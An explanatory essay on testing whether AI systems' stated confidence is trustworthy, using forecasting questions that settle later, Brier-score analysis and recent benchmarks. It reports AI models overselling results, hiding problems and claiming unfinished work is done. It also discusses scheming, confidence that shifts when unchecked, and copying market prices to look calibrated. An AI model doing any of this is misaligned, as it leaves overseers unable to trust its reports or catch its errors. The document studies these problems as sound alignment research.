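# Using forecasting questions that resolve later to test AI confidence on strategic and ethical judgments

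## Judgments that can be checked now, later or never

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with a date and a written rule for deciding the answer. Researchers use such questions to test how well AI systems predict and whether to believe a system that claims to be 80% sure of something. Nobody can look up the answer when the system responds, but a few weeks or months later researchers can compare the stated probabilities with what happened. Some people reason that if a system's confidence matches outcomes on these questions, it may also deserve some trust on questions of strategy and ethics that no event will settle.

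Suppose that in October a labour ministry official asks an AI system to prove that, in a standard model of wage bargaining where each side knows everything about the other, the two sides always agree without a strike. She also asks whether the railway workers' union will strike by the end of December, and whether the government should give up some economic growth for a more equal distribution of income. The system produces the proof, answers yes to both questions, and states 80% confidence in each of its three replies. Confidence here means the probability a system gives that its answer is right or that an event will happen.

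A mathematician can check the proof that same afternoon, and after that the 80% no longer matters. Nobody can check the strike forecast in October, but anyone who reads a newspaper can check it on 1 January. New statistics will be relevant to the question about growth and equality, because part of the disagreement is over how much a given redistribution reduces growth. Yet two ministers could agree on every past and future figure and still disagree about how much growth to give up for a more equal country.

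On the day she asks, the official can check neither the strike forecast nor the answer to the question about equality. By January, however, she will have some evidence about whether the system's 80% was justified. A delayed-resolution question is one that nobody can check when a system answers it but that a later event settles. It therefore lies between the proof and the ethical verdict. The proposal is to use such questions as a test bed, because the overseer at first can't check the answer, as with an unresolvable judgment, but later learns the outcome.

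### Where human ratings run out

Developers of language models lean heavily on human judgment in training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes several answers to a request and raters mark the one they prefer. People cannot rate every answer that training produces, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the reward model. In the common set-up the scores translate into probabilities. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

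$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so a lead of about 1.4 points corresponds to 80%. That is a kind of confidence too, but it is confidence about raters. A reward model could predict very well which of two essays on growth and equality the raters will like, and its 80% would still carry no information about which essay is right.

This does little harm while raters can tell good answers from bad ones. People working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have long worried about what happens when raters no longer can. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* mainly objected that existing techniques depend on human supervision, and predicted that many of them would fail on systems more capable than their supervisors. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) spoke about extending the method to harder tasks and said at the start that he had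 no solutions to present.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that for research tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise, "human approval does not indicate correctness". According to the paper, two options remain. One is scalable oversight, which improves the training signal, for example by splitting a hard task into pieces that people can judge. The other is generalisation, where developers train on easier tasks and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to the hard ones. Somebody then has to predict how far the behaviour will carry over, because nobody can measure performance on the hard tasks. Questions that resolve later are interesting largely as evidence for that prediction.

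Ryan Greenblatt's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) suggests what happens when raters cannot keep up. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, described working with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This behaviour was worst on large or difficult tasks whose results no program could easily test. He virtually never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a job badly. This is one researcher's experience, much of it with very hard tasks that the models worked on alone for long stretches, and he says ordinary use would turn up less of this behaviour. Anthropic has also released newer models since. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the training.

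A curator's note under the post explains why. Training can favour one strategy over another only as far as the grader can tell their results apart. If looking right scores as well as being right and takes less work, training will push the model towards looking right. The same applies to stated confidence. A rater who cannot check an answer but prefers a firm one rewards the model for sounding sure, which does not teach it to recognise when it is wrong.

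This matters more as people hand more over to AIs. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses the extreme case, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage other risks and make strategic decisions. Overseers could not review every judgment. If the AIs' stated confidence were reliable, overseers could accept answers given with 95% confidence and spend their time checking those given with 60%. Otherwise, this practice would let the worst errors through, because nobody would check the wrong answers given with 95% confidence.

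### Hard to check now, or hard to check at all

A reader of Greenblatt's post replied that much of what looks hard to check is only "hard to check now". In the reader's example, nobody can tell on the day a strategic memo arrives whether it is any good, but six months later its predictions have come true or failed, and the decisions people based on it have had consequences. The reader noted that AI companies already get a little of this delayed signal when users return with complaints after some weeks, and that they could ask for more by having a model propose a date to review what worked.

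The commenter then divided the hard-to-check work into work that can eventually be tested, such as forecasts, the predictions inside strategy memos, and software that has to run in production, and work that can't be tested in any reasonable time. Experts may disagree as much after two years as after a month about whether an alignment research agenda is any good, or whether a claim about the inner workings of a model is conceptually sound. The commenter conceded that the tasks Greenblatt most fears handing to AI systems are mostly of this second kind. But the commenter hoped that if training can improve calibration, roughly the match between how sure a system claims to be and how often it is right, a system might learn to admit that it is unsure and needs more time. That would be useful on the contested questions as well.

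That argument comes from a forum thread and has no data behind it, and its last step assumes without showing that calibration learned on questions that events settle will carry over to questions they don't. But the division is useful, and others have drawn similar ones from different starting points. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) contrasts building technology with understanding the world, under which it places forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. Building usually has better feedback loops, because it is easier to measure whether someone has developed a powerful technology than whether they correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. One remedy the paper proposes is having AI systems write and settle large numbers of forecasting questions. Tests of this general kind already exist. *Do Large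 Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced KalshiBench, a benchmark that uses prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to evaluate the calibration of language models.

Alignment research has a similar divide. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* expresses more hope about automating research that people can evaluate by experiments or formal methods than about automating what it calls conceptual alignment research. It proposes using the first kind to help automate the second, which is again a bet that success on work that can be checked this way will help with work that can't.

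The distinction between judgments that can be checked later and those that can never be checked is less clear than the comment suggests. In his post, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, by April 2027, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. He specified tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for the models of 2026, about as difficult to verify, and as far from typical use. But somebody will have to decide whether the problems have been "greatly reduced" on such tasks, and two honest judges could disagree. To be a forecasting question, a prediction needs both a date and a rule that leaves judges little to argue about.

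Unresolvable judgments include questions about hidden facts as well as disputes about values. One example is whether an AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly works against its overseers while appearing to cooperate. The question has a true answer, but that answer may stay hidden. In the discussion under his post, Greenblatt guessed that if the systems that first automate all of AI research were schemers, there was a 50% chance that evidence he would regard as a "smoking gun" would come to light.

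Strategic judgments are about which course of action best serves a goal when other actors and an uncertain future matter. Most of them combine several of these kinds of claim. Suppose the system writes a memo advising the labour ministry to offer the railway workers 4% now, because they will accept within a month, because they would otherwise strike by December, and because peace on the railways is worth the money. If the ministry makes the offer, it will know within a month whether the union accepts. But nobody will be able to observe whether the workers would have struck without the offer, and no later event will settle whether peace was worth the money. The commenter's six months would therefore test only one of the three reasons, which is useful but doesn't test the memo as a whole.

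### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Measuring whether a system's confidence is deserved requires a set of forecasts, because one outcome cannot settle the question. If the railway workers stay at work, that does not show that the 80% forecast was wrong, since events with a probability of 80% fail to happen one time in five.

Suppose a forecaster is asked whether each of ten unions in pay disputes will strike by 31 December. The forecaster gives five of them an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. On 1 January, the forecaster learns that four of the unions given 80% and one of those given 20% went on strike.

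Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Four of the five claims given 80% came true, as did one of the five given 20%, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on these ten questions. Discrimination, which some papers call refinement, is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that prove true than to those that don't. The forecaster does well on this too, since four of the five strikes were among the claims given 80%.

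The Brier score combines both in one number. It comes from Glenn Brier's 1950 paper in the *Monthly Weather Review* on verifying probability forecasts. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In the 80% group, each of the four strikes leaves a gap of 0.2, which squares to 0.04, and the one union that stayed at work leaves a gap of 0.8, which squares to 0.64. These squares add up to 0.80. The 20% group also has four squares of 0.04 and one of 0.64, so the total is 1.60 over ten forecasts and the Brier score is 0.16.

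Suppose a second forecaster knows only that about half of such disputes end in a strike, and says 50% for every union. Half the unions did strike, so this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts have no discrimination, so they are useless to an official who wants to know which services will stop running. Each forecast is off by 0.5, which squares to 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster can be calibrated without discrimination at any base rate (the share of events in a set that usually happens) by giving that rate as the forecast for every event.

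A third forecaster sorts the unions exactly as the first did but says 100% instead of 80%, and 0% instead of 20%. Eight forecasts are exactly right and contribute 0 each, and two are completely wrong and contribute 1 each, so the average over the ten is a Brier score of 0.20. This badly overconfident forecaster beats a perfectly calibrated one because its good sorting outweighs its exaggeration.

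The arithmetic behind this is exact. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts in group $k$ out of $N$ in all, $f_k$ the probability stated for that group, $o_k$ the share of its events that happened, and $\bar{o}$ the base rate. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1 - \bar{o})$$

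The first term measures the error in calibration and the second measures discrimination, which lowers the score. The last depends only on the questions.

| Probabilities stated | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Because of the base-rate term, comparing scores across different sets of questions can mislead. If only one dispute in ten ended in a strike, a forecaster who said 10% every time would score 0.09, much better than the 0.16 above, without knowing anything about any particular union. Calibration alone also doesn't help an overseer choose which of an AI system's answers to double-check. A system that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence levels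 don't show which answers are wrong.

One more property matters if people are going to train or select systems by their scores. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. The Brier score is proper. Someone who believes an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$ can expect a score of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

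which is lowest when $q = p$. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21 and a report of 100% has one of 0.30. Leave out the squaring, and the incentive flips. If the score is just the size of the gap, the honest report of 70% can expect 0.42 and the false report of 100% can expect 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. A rater who rewards a confident tone acts much like the unsquared score.

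Ten forecasts are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge anyone. A forecaster whose 80% claims come true only 60% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least four out of five come true. Serious tests need many questions, which is one reason it matters how people produce them.

### What could settle each kind of judgment

An AI can attach the same 80% confidence to any of the judgments below. The last column gives typical dates, but some proofs take experts years to check, and a counterexample occasionally ends a conceptual dispute overnight.

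| Kind of judgment | Example | What settles it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Two fully informed sides always agree without a strike | A step-by-step check by a mathematician or a proof-checking program | Now, or as soon as someone does the work |
| Event forecast | The railway workers will strike by 31 December | A public event, read by a written rule | On the date in the question |
| Forecast of a policy's effect | A higher minimum wage will reduce youth employment by 2% | Later statistics, together with an estimate of what would have happened without the policy | After some years, and often only in part, because economists may dispute the estimate |
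| Century-scale risk | There is a 5% chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by 2126 | The catastrophe, or a century without it; either outcome says little about whether 5% was right | Too late for anyone who has to decide now |
| Conceptual research claim | This alignment research agenda is on the right track | Experiments or proofs for some parts; for the rest, an agreement among experts that may not come | After years, or never |
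| Ethical verdict | The government should give up some growth for equality | No event; evidence can settle only the factual premises | Never |

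## How late-resolving questions are written, settled and scored

Writing and resolving hundreds of forecasting questions by hand is slow, because someone has to think of an event that could go either way, word the question so that nobody can dispute the answer, and look up the result months later. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models for nearly all of this work and produced 1,499 questions. The team works at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, and later used most of the questions to compare leading models.

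### From a news story to a rule with a date

The team began in late September 2025 with 2,500 texts, most of them news articles and the rest revenue forecasts for large American companies. For each text, an AI agent (a language model that can search the web and read pages over several steps) proposed up to seven rough questions. Without search, models made mistakes such as asking whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its operators had already moved it to 2026, or naming a source for the answer that did not exist.

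A second agent gave each rough question a date and a rule for settling it. Writing such a rule takes work. The labour ministry official's question about the railway workers, "Will they strike by the end of December?", doesn't specify whether a two-hour stoppage counts, whether a strike at one depot is enough, or what happens if the union calls a strike that a court then forbids. One question in the actual set was whether a union of Nigerian university staff would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. This wording removes most of the room for argument, but it treats a six-day strike the same as no strike.

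This stage produced 14,073 questions. Other agents graded each one for quality, ambiguity and whether another agent could settle it later, and only questions with the top mark on all three stayed in the set. After the team removed duplicates, 1,499 were left, about one in nine. The team also hired experienced forecasters to rate 149 of the generated questions. They accepted about 75%, found 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

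### Freezing the evidence

In the first run, agents researched every question on the live web in late October 2025, and the forecasting models worked from the agents' notes. Because the notes stayed the same, the team could later give them to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had not yet released when the agents did the research.

Testers often use pastcasting, which means forecasting an event that has already been settled, using only information available before it. A developer with a new model doesn't have to wait three months for a score, and can run the same test again after every change. The danger is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through the evidence the forecaster reads from leakage through the data its developers trained it on.

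*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), also from FutureSearch, introduces Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), which uses 1,417 of the 1,499 questions and is designed to close the first route. Instead of the live web, agents search about 10,100 web pages saved for each question, which can't be updated after the event.

An ordinary search engine with a date filter is much less safe. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested some in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. When they searched for "jan 6" and asked only for pages from before 2020, pages about American politics ranked high, although the date had no special link with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. One of the pages had a false date. It is harder to filter out the effect of later events on ranking, because even a correctly dated old page can rank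 high due to what people found important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 18.8 million news articles and let agents see only those dated on or before the day of the forecast. This lets them replay the same question at several past dates, but it relies on the articles' dates being right.

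Freezing the evidence doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Liptay's team therefore ran its main comparison on models whose training data ended before October 2025. When the team tried Claude Opus 4.7, whose data ran to January 2026, its forecasts seemed to draw on information from after the questions were asked. Stated cutoff dates are also only approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, and the model normally responded that it had no information about later events. But after Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They couldn't rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers had discussed such a meeting in October, but they recommend leaving a gap of some months after the stated cutoff or using only events from after a model's release. BTF-2 can't fairly test any model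 trained on the news of late 2025, so testers need fresh questions for those models.

A question can also give away its own answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 gives a model a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the model has the date of the test, it can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the tester already has an answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for similar reasons. Questions written from news reports after the event can be worse. One question in such a data set was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers correctly answered over 80% of the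 yes-or-no questions in that data set. Bosse's team avoided this problem by writing its questions before the outcomes occurred.

Leakage is especially harmful in a test of confidence. A model that has partly memorized an outcome and states 95% confidence will usually be right, so its confidence will look well founded. But memorization can't help it on a question that no event settles, because there is no outcome to memorize.

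### Recording the forecast and settling the question

Liptay's agents had to write a short rationale and then give a probability between 0 and 100. That probability can vary considerably from run to run. The team ran an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, and the forecasts for a single question had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. On 38% of these questions, some runs were on the right side of 50% and others on the wrong side. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to use a single run or the average of several before they can test whether a system's 80% is justified.

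AI also did most of the settling. In January 2026 three copies of Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each of the 1,499 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 provided another answer for the 131 questions where their answers differed. In the end, 436 questions were settled as yes, 1,058 as no and 5 as void. An expert then settled a random 100 by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each, and found four mistakes. Two answers were reversed, and two questions should have been void. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 96% of their questions could be settled by their rules and that about 95% of the settlements were correct. Because the expert checked only 100 questions, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, about 8% of questions have ended up void.

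Questions about events that did not happen were especially hard to resolve. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so the absence of reports is enough to settle that question. But someone has to search the sanctions list to find out whether the US Treasury added at least five people or entities connected with Venezuela, and the Gemini agents got that question wrong.

A few mistakes like these hardly affect a comparison between models, but they limit what the test can reveal about very high confidence. Suppose 2% of the answers are the wrong way round, as in the expert's sample. Claims that really deserve 99% will then seem to come true only

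$$0.99 \times 0.98 + 0.01 \times 0.02 \approx 0.97$$

of the time, and a sound 99% looks slightly overconfident. These are the answers an overseer would most like to accept without a second look. For BTF-2 Liptay's team removed questions that carried a risk of wrong settlement, which should reduce the problem.

### The questions that drop out

The filters selected for questions that are easy to settle, and they removed eight of every nine drafts. The remaining questions are mostly about public acts by named institutions and numbers in official tables, all within eleven weeks. If an official wants to know whether the government will regain the railway union's trust, the question has to be rewritten as "Will the union sign an agreement by 31 December?" or dropped.

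This limits what she can conclude from a good score. Suppose a system makes 900 claims at 80% confidence, 100 of them can be written as questions with a clear rule for settling them, and 80 of those come true. The system is perfectly calibrated on the 100. But nobody has checked the other 800, so the share of true claims among all 900 could be anything from 9% to 98%. To narrow that range, someone has to argue that the discarded claims resemble the scored ones, even though they differ at least in lacking a clear rule.

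Ye's team also filtered the questions for Forecast-Dojo, keeping only events on which people had bet actively for more than a week and for which the news archive held enough evidence to support an informed forecast. This suits a test of research skills, but it also removes the questions on which a good forecaster would mostly have to admit ignorance, which are important for a test of confidence.

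Clear rules and short deadlines also skew the answers towards no. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to no. Across the whole set, about 29% of the events happened, while the models gave them an average probability between 37% and 42%. A model could have looked much better calibrated by lowering every forecast. Doing so would improve its scores on any set of questions made this way, but might worsen them on questions where delay isn't the usual reason for a no.

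The questions are also unevenly spread across topics. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. Paleka's team examined 6,402 of its questions and found that half came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. In KalshiBench, 43% of the 300 test questions were about sports and entertainment, and only four were about economics. BTF-2 is closer to what a ministry might ask, with about 36% of its questions on regulation and US government policy and 12% on the economy and markets.

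### Taking a Brier score apart

Liptay's team gave four leading models the same search tools and plain instructions. The table splits each agent's Brier score into calibration error, discrimination and the base-rate term. The team measured calibration error and discrimination, and the base-rate term follows from those two figures and the Brier score.

| Agent | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate term | Brier score |
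|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.199 | 0.131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.198 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.198 | 0.151 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.201 | 0.165 |

A base-rate term of about 0.20 means that a little over a quarter of the events happened, and that a forecaster who gave this rate every time would also score about 0.20. The Opus agent adds 0.005 to that for its errors in calibration and takes off 0.073 for discrimination, which gives 0.131. The Grok agent adds only 0.003, but takes off only 0.039. It is the best calibrated of the four and the least accurate. (It ran on 1,300 questions, because of technical failures on the rest.)

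The square root of the calibration error gives the typical gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. An error of 0.003 corresponds to a gap of between 5 and 6 percentage points, 0.005 to 7 points, and 0.012 to 11 points. Part of each gap is due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of about 0.001 with 1,417 questions in ten groups. The 0.002 difference in calibration error between Grok and Opus may well be due to chance, but their difference in discrimination is not. Perfect calibration would improve Opus's score to 0.126 and Grok's to 0.162, which would hardly change the difference between them.

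An overseer who selected systems by calibration alone could easily pick the wrong one. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred does. Another gives five favourites 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each. One of the five favourites wins, so the observed rate in the 10% group is 20%, and this forecaster's calibration is worse even though the forecasts are more informative. The full Brier score, where lower is better, favours the second forecaster, with 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

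BTF-2 also shows that a model's calibration can depend on how it gets its information. In another run, the four models forecast nearly the same questions from ready-made research notes instead of searching for themselves. Grok's calibration error rose from 0.003 to 0.020, which means its typical gap grew from under 6 points to 14. GPT-5.4's error rose from 0.010 to 0.026 and Opus's from 0.005 to 0.015, while Gemini's stayed at 0.012. Liptay's team has no explanation for the differences. Anyone relying on such a test would have to use the model in the same set-up as the testers.

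### Why one outcome is not enough, and how many are

The Nigerian union held no qualifying strike. The Opus agent had given the strike a 72% probability and FutureSearch's own forecasting system had given it 30%, so their squared errors were 0.52 and 0.09. FutureSearch's system scored better, but one outcome isn't enough to show that 72% was too high.

A single outcome is weak evidence for choosing between two forecasters whose forecasts are close together. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, another gives it 80%, and the official initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the event happens, her confidence in the second forecaster should rise from 50% to 53%, because the second gave the event 80/70, or 1.14, times the probability that the first did. If it doesn't happen, her confidence in the first should rise from 50% to 60%.

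With many outcomes the evidence adds up. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of $n$ independent claims and is right to do so, the share that comes true will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of $0.4/\sqrt{n}$. For ten claims that is 13 percentage points, and for a hundred it is 4. Suppose a tester wants to find fault with a sound 80% no more than one time in twenty, and wants a four-in-five chance of noticing if the true rate is only 70%. The usual approximation gives

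$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.8 - 0.7}\right)^2 \approx 137$$

Checking whether forecasts made at 80% confidence are well calibrated takes about 140 claims, all given 80%. BTF-2 has 1,417 questions, barely enough to provide that many at each of ten confidence levels if the forecasts were spread evenly, and they rarely are. Comparing two forecasters is easier because both answer the same questions, so much of the chance variation cancels out. Liptay's team says BTF-2 can detect a difference of 0.004 in the Brier score.

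The 140 claims also have to be independent. Bosse's set includes questions on whether the Atlantic hurricane season of 2025 would bring at least 15 named storms, at least 4 major hurricanes, and a total storm energy above a certain level. One quiet season could settle all three the same way. If questions come in clusters of $m$ and the outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only about

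$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.3, 140 questions do the work of 38, and the tester would need about 520.

Linked outcomes also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2024 who faces a long list of questions on American policy in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidential election. Suppose the election is a toss-up and each policy has a 90% chance under one candidate and 10% under the other. The honest forecast is 50% for each policy, which scores 0.25 whoever wins (lower is better). A forecaster who assumes the first candidate will win and says 90% each time can expect 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if not. The average, 0.41, is much worse, but the gamble still beats the honest forecast half the time. With many entrants, the top scorer will probably be one that made the lucky bet, so anyone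 who chooses the top scorer will be choosing an overconfident system. Paleka's team doesn't claim that current models do this on purpose. It suggests testing over several separate periods, so that one election can't decide all the results.

### How well calibrated current systems are

KalshiBench (December 2025) reports the most discouraging results. It gave five models 300 prediction market questions and no search tool, and told them to be calibrated. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average gap of 12 percentage points between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Its Brier score was 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 it would have scored by answering 40%, the share of events that happened, every time. The other four models scored worse than 0.24. Of the 20 events to which Claude gave 90% or more, 14 happened. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly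 be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, which is still below 90%.

GPT-5.2 had the worst result, with an average gap of 39.5 points, but that figure is probably too high. The prompt asked for a yes or no and then for the probability of yes. GPT-5.2 gave a probability above 50% for all but one of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the events happened, so it could not have kept answering yes and still been right 65% of the time, as it was. It must often have answered no and then given a high number, apparently to show confidence in the no. If its numbers are read that way, its average confidence was 80%, about 15 points above its accuracy, which is still marked overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports that when GPT-5.2 stated more than 90%, its answer was wrong 28% of the time.

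The typical gaps on BTF-2, published in April 2026, look better, at between 5 and 11 points. But the BTF-2 agents could search through thousands of pages, worked on different questions, and used newer models, so the difference doesn't measure four months of progress. FutureSearch's own system did best, with a calibration error of 0.002, a typical gap of 4 to 5 points, and a Brier score of 0.119, against 0.130 for Opus on the same 1,367 questions. It combines several techniques, one of which corrects new forecasts using the record of old ones. The company sells forecasts from such a system, so it has an interest in showing that its own agent beats what anyone can get from a general-purpose model, though less of one in how those models rank against each other. Scott Alexander tried the commercial version and reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that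 one forecast took five minutes and cost $8.

Most comparisons of newer models use overall accuracy, which mixes calibration with discrimination. In September 2026 Ye and colleagues reported on 12 models, the latest of them GPT-5.6 Sol. Access to news and other research tools improved the Brier score of all 12, but they all still did worse than prediction market prices from the same dates. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498, though traders may have had information that was not in the news archive. These scores look much worse than BTF-2's only because most of the questions had more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every answer. A forecast that spread the probability evenly would have scored 0.771.

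### Comparisons with human forecasters

AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round of ForecastBench, which the institute runs, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, better than the 0.101 of GPT-4.5, the best model. By July 2026, the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

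The superforecasters, however, had last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute statistically adjusted the scores for question difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* to measuring improving machines against a frozen human record. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it relayed another worry, that if enough systems enter every two weeks, one will beat the human score by luck. The objections are sound, even though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in defending human forecasters, and the institute concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

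Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids this difficulty. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in Hindustan Times, reports that an AI won the Metaculus seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the ranking. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a deficit of 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, which is far too small to tell from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Metaculus sells forecasting tournaments and the services of its professionals,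 so it too has a commercial interest in the subject, though not an obvious one in which side wins.

Some of the companies behind these systems also bet on their forecasts. FutureSearch reported a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Profits show that a system's forecasts were sometimes more accurate than the market's, but they are weak evidence of its calibration because a trader can choose which questions to bet on.

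These scores also may not measure a system's own judgment. Many benchmark questions come from prediction markets, and Paleka's team warned that a system that finds the current price can simply repeat it. ForecastBench even gives entrants the price on part of the benchmark. In August 2026, a pseudonymous analyst published a check of how entrants used it (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). Of the 527 forecasters that had entered, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after accounting for the number of forecasters tested. A system can be very well calibrated by copying prices. But the official's question about growth and equality has no price to copy, so if a system earned its good record that way, the record is not evidence of how it would state its confidence on that question.

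## What must hold for tested confidence to carry over

Suppose an AI system made 500 forecasts at 80% confidence without copying market prices, and 400 of them came true. The labour ministry official also has 500 judgments from the same system that no event will settle, each stated at 80% confidence. One is that the railway union's leaders were bluffing when they threatened to strike last year. She would like to conclude that about 400 of these judgments are right too.

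Write $c$ for the stated confidence, and let $Y$ be 1 if a claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. The forecasts let her estimate how often claims at confidence $c$ are right when events settle them. She wants to know how often such claims are right when no event does. She therefore needs

$$P_{\text{unsettled}}(Y=1 \mid c) = P_{\text{settled}}(Y=1 \mid c)$$

at 80% and at every other level she means to rely on. Three conditions have to hold:

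1. Each unsettled judgment is either right or wrong, so $Y$ has a value even if nobody ever learns it.
2. Confidence relates to correctness in the same way in both sets.
3. The system answers in the same way whether or not it expects anyone to check.

The claim about the bluff meets the first condition, because the leaders either meant to strike or they didn't. Philosophers dispute whether a moral verdict meets it. The third condition is strictly part of the second, since a system that states higher confidence when nobody is checking changes the relation between its confidence and its correctness. But it helps to keep the third separate, because testers can investigate it differently.

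### Why more forecasts don't help

Suppose the system has the same record in two ministries, with 400 of its 500 forecasts correct in each. In one ministry, 400 of its 500 unsettled judgments are also right, but in the other only 300 are. The staff can't tell which ministry they work in, because everything they can observe is the same. Another 50,000 forecasts would show very precisely how often forecasts made with 80% confidence come true, but the staff still couldn't tell the difference. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the available kind of data doesn't determine the quantity they want, however much of it they collect.

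Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a version of this for LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers. In their proof, a judge gives the same score to every answer in a new domain, where either a quarter or three quarters of the answers are correct. A method that uses checked answers only from the old domain has to report the same probability in both cases, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. For the two ministries, the safest guess is 70%, which is off by 10 points either way.

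Some methods give a list of possible answers instead of a probability, and guarantee that the list will contain the right one, say, 90% of the time. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, such a method can keep its guarantee in a new domain only by listing almost every possible answer, if it has no checked answers from that domain and makes no assumption linking it to the old one. For a yes-or-no question, the list would usually have to include both answers.

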